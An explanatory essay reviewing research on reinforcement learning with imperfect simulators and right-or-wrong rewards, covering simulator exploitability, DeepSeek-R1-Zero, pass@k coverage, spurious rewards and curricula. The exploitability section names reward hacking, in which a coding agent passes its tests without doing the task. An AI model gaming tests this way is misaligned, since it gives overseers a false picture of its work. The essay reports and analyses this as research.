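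Their results also show roughly what early stopping can do. On the Object tasks, success without the detector reached 54.2% after 120 rounds of practice, then fell to 49.6% after 200. Stopping at 120 rounds would have avoided the 4.6-point drop and beaten every result that Chen and colleagues list for the detector on those tasks at α = 0.3. On Spatial and Goal, however, success without the detector was still rising at 200 rounds, so stopping early would have left it lower. Choosing when to stop requires tests outside the simulator, which take time on a real robot.

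Chen and colleagues' training objective also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Their comparison removes the detector but keeps this penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty helps.

On two tasks with a real G1 robot, the starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 after practice without the detector and 32 after practice with it. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the detector recognises bad predictions. People marked 18 of 50 clips as hallucinated, and when each of these was paired with each sound clip, the detector scored the hallucinated one higher in about 94% of pairs. A measure of image quality alone did so in only 31%, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture does not indicate an accurate prediction. However, the detector was trained on clips of recorded movements, and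 long training may lead a policy to kinds of errors that those clips did not contain.

### When a simulator reverses the order of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem in terms of rankings. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in the real world, and J′(π) its expected reward in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

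J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

The first policy does better than the second in reality but worse in the simulator. The same definition describes reward hacking if two reward functions replace the two worlds, such as when a coding agent passes its tests without doing the task.

An example from one of the paper's proofs works well with a robot holding a box. The robot earns 1 for every step that it holds the box and nothing after dropping it. One policy uses a firm grip, which never fails, and the other a loose grip, which fails 1% of the time at each step. The simulator has the two grips the wrong way round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards are:

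| Policy | Real world | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm grip | 100 | 50.3 |
| Loose grip | 50.3 | 100 |

Each of the simulator's single-step predictions is off by at most one percentage point, yet it ranks a policy above one worth twice as much. The small error matters because the robot faces the same risk at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policies are worth 10 and 9.2, so choosing the wrong one loses much less value.

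Such reversals are almost unavoidable under the conditions of the paper's main theorem. The simulator reverses at least one pair of policies unless it ranks them all exactly as the real world does. The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, and neither the real world nor the simulator may give every policy the same value. The set of possible policies must also be large enough to contain some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own.

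The proof treats a policy as a point in a space of action probabilities. At each point, the real world and the simulator each have a direction in which reward rises fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the reward in one and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the rankings are identical. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

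An imperfect simulator can therefore be safe in this sense, despite the paper's title, but only if its errors leave the whole ranking intact. Patching can remove the reversals that a policy has found, but by the theorem, others remain unless the patch makes the rankings identical.

This result is weaker for robotics than it may sound, because a single reversed pair makes a simulator exploitable, even if the two policies differ by a trivial amount or training would never produce either of them. The simulator could still rank the best policy first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much in practice. The condition on the set of policies may also fail for a neural network that controls a robot from images, because the network has far fewer parameters than there are possible images and so can't adjust its behaviour for each image separately.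 Its simulator could still be exploitable, since the paper finds no general guarantee for smaller sets of policies.

A relaxed definition leaves out the trivial cases. A simulator is ε-exploitable if it reverses two policies whose values differ by more than ε both in reality and in the simulator. Whether this can happen depends on the simulator's error and on how far ahead the policy plans. Let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any state and action, measured by total variation distance (the greatest difference in probability that the two worlds give to any set of next states). In the example of the two grips, δ is 0.01. The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the horizon is no longer than

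H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The paper calls H the safe horizon. For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps would require an error of about 0.01%. The two-grip example shows that no horizon longer than H is safe for every simulator with the same δ, but a particular simulator may do much better. In one of the paper's small examples, δ was 0.81 and the formula ruled out only reversals larger than 8.79, but the largest that occurred was 0.66.

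The formula is of little use for a video model because δ counts every difference between the predicted and the real image. A generated image of a box rarely matches the camera image pixel for pixel, so δ is close to 1 even when the box is in the right place, and the safe horizon shrinks to about 1 + ε steps. A useful limit for robots would have to count only the errors that affect the reward, such as whether the box is in the hand.

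## Language models rewarded only for the final answer

A language model can learn from maths problems with known answers without a simulator. It writes out a solution, and a program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is about as sparse as AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero wins some early games because its opponent is equally matched. A language model has no such opponent, so to earn its first rewards it must already be able to solve some of the problems.

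### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried.

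The reward had two parts of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether a maths answer matched the known result or a program passed test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between two tags. DeepSeek's introduction describes the reward as depending only on correctness, which leaves out the format reward. The format reward can give different scores to wrong attempts, but it teaches only layout. No part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, since DeepSeek had tried process reward models and abandoned them.

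DeepSeek ran 10,400 GRPO updates, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

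Part of the rise in this curve came after DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, about 8,200 updates into training. Both the score and the response length jumped. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model. A limit of about 8,000 tokens at first lowered the model's accuracy, which took 1,000 to 2,000 updates to recover. When the limit doubled, its AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62% within 500 updates.

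R1-Zero learned to get answers right, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek wanted readable reasoning, but the reward didn't depend on how readable the reasoning was. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

### The model that training starts from

A right-or-wrong reward was enough because V3-Base could already solve some problems. If it had solved every training question 15.6% of the time, its initial rate on AIME, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one success. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share was probably lower, but the model still had many successes to learn from in the first updates. DeepSeek says the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, some of it with worked reasoning, which let the model produce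 plausible solutions that the reward could reinforce. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

In DeepSeek's early experiments with this method, two models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek concludes that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

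Size can't be the whole explanation, because *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a success with a 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen2-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version. Its mathematical pretraining may have given it the early successes that DeepSeek's own small models lacked. The base model dates from August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it can't have learned to reason from that model's outputs.

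Shunyu Yao generalises the point in *The Second Half* (2025). He recalls that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to master Dota 2 but never came close to using a computer or navigating the web with it, and that agents trained in one domain didn't transfer to another. He argues that they lacked the prior knowledge that comes from language pretraining. He suggests that priors may matter more than the algorithm or the environment, although they can come from work unrelated to reinforcement learning. Jason Wei puts the point in practical terms in his essay *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, writing that imitation gets the pass rate above zero and the model then learns best from its own attempts.

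Some evidence supports Yao's ranking of priors above algorithms. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with six algorithms. The model began at 10.2% on held-out competition problems, and all six runs ended between 23.8% and 28.1%. When DeepSeek changed the starting model but kept broadly the same method, the result went from almost no improvement to a large one. The results of the Minecraft experiments with VPT also depended on the starting policy.

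Neither the prior nor the reward works alone, so it is harder to settle which matters more. V3-Base already had its prior but still failed most AIME problems until it was trained with the reward.

### What pass@k can show

If the base model supplies the successes, reinforcement learning might only make it produce them more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.01%. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

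| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check hundreds of answers. Someone who can't check answers gains nothing from the base model's rare successes on B, because they can't tell which answers are correct.

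To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k they report. When k equals n, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one lucky attempt at an otherwise unsolved problem raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

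Guessing is a more serious problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random would give a pass@1,024 of about 64%. To rule out guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems the base model solved. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had a valid solution for five of six and the trained model for four of six. They also tested programming, where a guess almost never passes every test, and saw the same pattern.

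If guessing has been ruled out, a high pass@k therefore shows that a model can solve a problem within k attempts. When pass@k is low, the model may still be able to solve the problem with more attempts. In the example above, the trained model would almost certainly solve problem B in 50,000 attempts.

### Higher scores and narrower coverage

Yue and colleagues found that, across mathematics, programming and visual problems, trained models scored higher than base models at small k, but base models caught up or overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. The table shows how results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed during training with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems.

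| Updates | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 updates more than double single-attempt accuracy and hardly change coverage. The next 300 updates mostly improve performance on the training problems, and on new problems the model loses more coverage than it gains in accuracy.

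Yue and colleagues say that base models "consistently" come out ahead at large k, but "equal or ahead" would be more accurate, because their results include exceptions. After 150 updates, the trained model's pass@256 on the MATH-500 benchmark was 97.2%, against 96.2% for the base model. A model trained with the Reinforce++ algorithm also finished slightly above the base model on the competition problems.

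Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems within its budget. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the base model could solve 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. They conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. They contrast this training with distillation, in which a small model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k they tested.

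ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, disputes the bound. After much longer training on a wider mix of tasks, its model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025), Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage elsewhere to overly short training runs and over-specialised base models. Yue and colleagues trained for only 450 updates and leave open whether more training could eventually enable a model to solve problems its base model cannot.

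*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides evidence both that training draws on abilities the base model already has and that it improves reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29 GSM8K problems right only after training, but the base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. These problems were not very difficult for the base model, whose single attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time. Most of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format. However, 2,000 further updates raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking, which the paper counts as a modest gain in reasoning.

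The evidence is also limited in scale. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' comparisons has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as V3-Base, and the models in the 2026 experiments discussed here are smaller still. A bound that holds for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for a few hundred updates may not hold for the models that large companies train for much longer.

Narrowing itself has a plausible mechanism. In the two-problem example, 99.7% of groups of 16 attempts at problem A contain a success, but only 28% of groups at problem B do, so A supplies most of the learning signal. Nguyen and colleagues add that an update for one problem can damage another. If the model trains on response y to problem x, the log-probability of response y′ to problem x′ changes by approximately

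Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × K × A

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K measures how similarly the two responses depend on the network's parameters. If a wrong answer to x resembles a correct answer to x′, then K is positive and A is negative, and the correct answer becomes less likely. A problem that the model rarely solved may then stop producing successes, after which nothing pulls it back.

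In these experiments, average pass@256 on four benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 updates. The more that training reduced the probability of other correct solutions, the more pass@k fell. The proposed remedy is to train only on problems with a low success rate. With this change, pass@k rose throughout training in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The remedy also changes the KL penalty, so the choice of problems may not explain all of the improvement. The usual penalty measures divergence in the same direction as Dreamer 4's, while Nguyen and colleagues use VPT's direction, which does more to preserve rarely used solutions. Yue and colleagues found that the usual penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it does not reliably preserve coverage.

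### Rewards that carry no information

Other experiments have tested whether the reward needs to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding only the format or rewarding wrong answers also raised scores. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

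Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping gives random rewards a consistent effect, even though a response is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one. With the usual 20% limit, a token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase. The lower limit is 0.72, so clipping can stop a decrease. Random updates would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already favours, which for Qwen's maths models includes solving problems by writing code.

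Others blame contamination, meaning the test problems were in the pretraining data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

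*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) doubts that contamination explains the effect, because the problems it used for training do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen's pretraining data. This answers only part of the objection, since a model that has memorised the test can score higher on it whatever problems it trains on, and the paper acknowledges reports of contamination in MATH-500. It proposes instead that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

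Newer evidence also casts doubt on whether the effect is specific to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the maths questions in training with strings of random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and write the answer on a marked line. With rewards decided by coin toss, an early OLMo 2 model's score on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training prompts contained no maths questions, so training can't have taught the model to solve them. The model may have learned to apply skills it already had whenever it saw the instruction, or to present its answers in the expected form.

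A rising score does not necessarily mean that the reward taught the behaviour. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control. A test written after pretraining also guards against memorised answers.

R1-Zero's improvement looks more solid than that, though the evidence is indirect. The finished R1 model solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training. Qwen2-Math-7B, trained the same way as R1-Zero, scored 18.1% on those problems, compared with 4.6% for its instruction-tuned version. Memorising the test questions can't easily explain either result.

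### Coverage and composition

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show theoretically, in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, that in many cases reinforcement learning can't succeed efficiently without good coverage. Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to the responses that an ideal policy would produce. A simple measure is the ratio of the ideal policy's probability for a response to the base model's. If the ideal policy always gives one answer and the base model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio is 1,000, which is also the average number of attempts the base model needs to produce that answer.

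Coverage is not sufficient, because a reward for the final answer doesn't identify the steps that led to it. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model that already has a set of skills and must learn which one to apply at each step. For each skill and step they define a task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(correct final answer | the model uses the skill) / P(correct final answer | it does not)

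The expected update makes the skill more likely at that step if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1, even when the skill is the right one.

Suppose a model chooses equally often between a sound method and a shortcut that gives the right answer 10% of the time. If the model is poor at the later steps, the sound method might succeed only 5% of the time. Then ρ is 0.5, and the sound method accounts for a third of the successes that training reinforces, so training favors the shortcut. If a better base model completes the sound method 60% of the time, ρ is 6 and the sound method makes up 86% of the successes, so training with the same reward favors the sound method.

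Barzilai and colleagues prove that when the correct skill has a sufficient advantage at each step, training finds the whole sequence of skills in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. Problems where a partly correct solution improves the odds of earning the reward can have this property. If partial correctness gives no such advantage, learning can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong sequence that sometimes earns the reward.

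Their model assumes, partly because of Yue and colleagues' findings, that training only selects among existing skills, so it isn't independent evidence that reinforcement learning creates no new ones. But it does suggest why the argument over new abilities is hard to resolve. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time, it will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any pass@k experiment to detect. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 35% of the time. The trained model can then do a task that the base model in practice could not, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

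## Problems the model never solves at the start

When every sampled attempt at a problem fails, a right-or-wrong reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to solve this by rewarding partly correct attempts, adding easier problems or using help from stronger models. Each approach has worked on some tasks and failed on others.

### Partial credit on factory puzzles

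*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a computer game from 2010. The player builds a factory that sorts robots, each carrying a tape of coloured squares. The factory can read and remove the colour at the front of a tape, or add a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with their own small programming language and wrote new puzzles, so a model can't have seen the solutions in pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, a program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

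The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts. Its true success rate may still be above zero, because even 12,800 straight failures (128 for each of the 100 test puzzles) would be compatible with an average rate of up to about 1 in 4,000.

Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 742 other HAS puzzles and compared three rewards. For each update, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles.

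| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Stalls after about 100 updates, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed at first, then the all-or-nothing reward | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 updates, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit is the share of tests a program passes. It reaches 1 only when the program passes them all, so the best policy is the same as under the strict reward. But training with partial credit alone got stuck far from that policy. One likely reason is that a wrong program can earn a lot of partial credit. For example, if half the test tapes contain the pattern, a program that accepts every tape scores 0.5.

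It is less obvious why removing the partial credit later should help. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts contains a full solution. Partial credit keeps reinforcing small improvements to wrong programs in the other 624 groups, whereas under the strict reward those groups have no effect, so the rare full solutions determine the updates. This explanation fits the results, but Sun and colleagues did not test it.

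Some attempts probably succeed even during the flat stretch. Each update uses 768 attempts, so a success rate of just 0.01% would produce about 35 full solutions over 450 updates. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for networks that first memorise their training examples and much later begin to generalise, and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. But the rise could occur without a sudden discovery, because each success makes the next one more likely. The success rate should therefore grow slowly while it is low and quickly afterwards.

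A flat stretch of this length takes more than a day on 16 high-end graphics processors, and Sun and colleagues tried two ways to shorten it. The first method saved successful programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The rise started earlier but was then slower. The second showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. The rise again started earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong program.

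The same flat stretch and sudden rise appeared with Nemotron-14B on HAS, and with the original model on two other kinds of problem. The original model could already solve some problems of both kinds at the start, so those two runs are weak evidence about problems that a model never solves. On one of the two kinds, a pattern-matching family called REGEX, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had learned the task.

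Partial credit did not work on every puzzle family. On PREPEND, a harder one, the share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution. Sun and colleagues conclude that whether the method works depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the puzzles.

Another part of DELTA tests how far learned skills extend. In it, the model writes programs to predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The model solved some of the basic scenes before training, so training used the strict reward from the start. After training, the model solved 70–85% of new basic scenes, 50–75% of easy ones, 15–50% of medium ones and under 10% of hard ones. On scenes that combined features it had only seen separately, such as a moving container and gravity, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%.

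Success stayed near zero on scenes with a different kind of motion, such as a ball whose path repeats exactly because the container turns in step with its bounces. The laws of motion are the same in these scenes, so a correct simulation should handle them. The learned programs may work only for motion like that in the training scenes, but these tests also used a different prompt format, which could explain some of the failures.

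### Dense rewards that stay at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several denser rewards on a different task, and none worked. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with ten arms of ten nodes each, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. Picking an arm at random and following it without mistakes would give the right path one time in ten, but their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a correct path during training.

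They tested two methods that reward individual steps of the reasoning. VinePPO, from 2024, scores a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success:

score of a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Here V is the share of the model's continuations from that point that succeed, out of three in these experiments. If every continuation fails, V is zero before and after each step, so every score is zero. Rewarding Progress uses the same formula, but a different policy, called the prover, generates the continuations. Rewarding Progress trained a network to predict V, while Prakash and Buvanesh ran the continuations directly. A third method changed the training objective to favour at least one success among several attempts, in the hope of making the attempts more varied.

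All three methods failed completely, as did the plain right-or-wrong reward. Implementation errors probably didn't cause the failures, because all four methods solved a small version of the task with three arms of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

Both studies added a denser reward to a task with no early successes, yet they got opposite results. Their experiments differed in several ways.

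| | Factory puzzles | Graph search |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 4 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Attempts per problem in each update | 16 | 5 |
| What the denser reward measures | Share of tests passed | Change in the chance of final success |
| Denser reward if every attempt fails | Can still rank the attempts | Zero, unless a stronger prover is used |
| When it applies | Only at the start | Throughout training |

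The best-supported explanation is that a program that fails overall can still get credit for passing a test, whereas VinePPO gives no credit until a continuation reaches the right answer. Prakash and Buvanesh checked and found that no continuation by the model or the standard prover succeeded at any point in training.

That explanation doesn't cover Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments with stronger provers. They trained two provers on easier graphs, and one of them on the hard graphs too. The two could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these provers, the step scores were nonzero 50–60% of the time, but the model still failed to learn and often filled its responses with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh believe the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. This is conjecture, since they did not vary that difference on its own.

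Model size, group size and the switch to a strict reward might also matter, but neither study tested them as explanations. A more direct comparison would be to give partial credit for the share of the path that is correct, then switch to the right-or-wrong reward, as Sun and colleagues did. The graph results show that rewards derived from final success can fail when there is no success, but without such a test they don't show that dense rewards fail in general.

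### Which easier problems help

Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to solve the hard graphs by mixing in easier ones, without changing the right-or-wrong reward or the algorithm. The choice of easier graphs was important.

| Graphs added in equal proportion to the hard ones | Does the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 arms of 2 nodes | No |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | Yes |
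| All three kinds | Yes |

The model's written reasoning suggests why. After training on graphs with two arms, it often explored only two arms before answering. After training on graphs with two-node arms, it looked up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to go back and try another arm. Both strategies solve the easier graphs but fail on the hard ones. Because it is hard to predict which problems will teach a useful strategy, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every difficulty available.

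They suggest that easier graphs teach the model skills, such as following an arm to its end and backtracking, that leave it fewer possibilities to search through on harder ones. They present this as a belief, but a result from one of their provers gives it some support. That prover had trained only on graphs with five arms of five nodes, and it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The easier graphs had therefore taught it most of what it needed, and its attempts at the hard ones no longer all failed.

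Sun and colleagues also tried easier problems instead of partial credit on the factory puzzles. They trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. The intermediate families were about equally difficult for language models. In REGEX, a program must recognise a repeating colour pattern. In COMPR, it must read the tape as a binary number and accept the robot if the number is large enough. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but its success rate stayed low after COMPR.

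Sun and colleagues attribute the result to shared structure, since REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns. The experiment shows that equal difficulty is not enough, but it includes only one family of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of shared structure from the effects of the many other differences between REGEX and COMPR.

### Chaining school problems together

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) build their own curriculum by chaining together school-level word problems from GSM8K, and they reward the model only for the final answer. In one example, a babysitter paid $12 an hour works for 50 minutes and earns $10. In the next problem, a girl wants a wallet that costs ten times that answer, or $100. She has half the price and receives $15 and then $30, so she needs $5 more. In the last problem, someone writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice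 a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems, so with independent errors it should complete 68.5% of two-problem chains. In fact it completed 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues account for the difference with an additional factor:

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1), with s_0 = 1

Here p is the success rate on single problems, s_j is the chance that every answer up to the jth problem is correct, and σ_j is the extra reliability needed at that depth, for example to keep track of earlier answers. If σ_j is well below 1, long chains fail even when p is close to 1.

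Under this model, training only on full-length chains takes exponentially more attempts as the chains get longer. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. If each link succeeds half the time, a 10-link chain succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and a 20-link chain about once in a million, so the longer chain needs about 1,000 times as many attempts for an equally clear signal. The useful change from each update also shrinks exponentially with chain length.

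A curriculum that adds one link at a time avoids this problem by making each link reliable before adding the next. For a 50% chance of completing 20 links, each must succeed about 96.6% of the time, and for 40 links about 98.3%. The number of attempts per update grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. The proof assumes the model keeps what it has learned and that each depth has separate parameters, which is not how a language model works. Under the same assumptions, a reward for each correct link is as efficient as the curriculum. Such a reward depends on whether the link itself is correct, so it resembles the tests in the factory puzzles more than VinePPO's scores.

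Motwani and colleagues trained the model for 200 updates at each length from one to five. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with the accuracy from other ways of using the same amount of computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
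| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Lengths one to five, mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One length at a time, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The staged curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of four and five, and the model also solved some longer chains that it had never trained on. The trained model stayed ahead on these longer chains even with 128 attempts per problem, which Motwani and colleagues count as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K, although a gain of 5.4 points on a 30-problem test is less than two problems.

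The table also gives estimates of σ_2 to σ_5, which are about 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 before training and 0.79, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.61 after. The improvement on chains of five therefore comes mainly from better performance at the second and fourth problems, with no gain in reliability at the fifth. But σ includes every effect that the independent-error calculation leaves out, so it could reflect the strange quantities that chaining can produce as well as any difficulty in keeping track of answers.

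These results only partly support the theory. Before training, the model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains, so up to 44% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. That is a weak signal, but successes were far more common than the exponentially rare ones in the proof, so something else may have caused the poor result of training on chains of five alone. Mixing all the lengths also left the model much worse than before, whereas mixing all the difficulties worked for Prakash and Buvanesh.

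### When the next difficulty is too far away

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of when training on problems of mixed difficulty should work. They analyse a very small transformer (the type of network used in language models) that must apply a list of L instructions in order. It can already carry out a single instruction, and reinforcement learning must teach it to find the right one at each step. It is rewarded only for a correct final state.

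Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. For a problem of length L, the learning signal is roughly proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The factor Δ^L makes the signal tiny for long problems until each step is reliable. The factor 1 − Δ makes it fade once the model has nearly mastered the problem. With Δ = 0.9, the signal is 0.059 for problems of length 5, 0.021 for length 15 and only 0.0009 for length 45. (This treats Δ as the same for every length. In the theory it is lower for longer problems, because there are more instructions to confuse, so the real gap is wider.)

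In a training mix with lengths 5, 15 and 45, the 15-step problems begin to contribute while the 5-step problems still provide a strong signal, and together they improve the model until it can learn from the 45-step problems. With no intermediate length, the model can at first learn only from the short problems, and their signal fades as it masters them. The success rate on the long problems then stays flat for a long time before rising quickly. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, keeping the ratio between neighbouring lengths moderate makes these flat stretches much shorter.

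In a small experiment with problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45, progress on each length led to progress on the next. With only lengths 5 and 35, success on the length-35 problems stayed near zero throughout, even though they were shorter than the length-45 problems.

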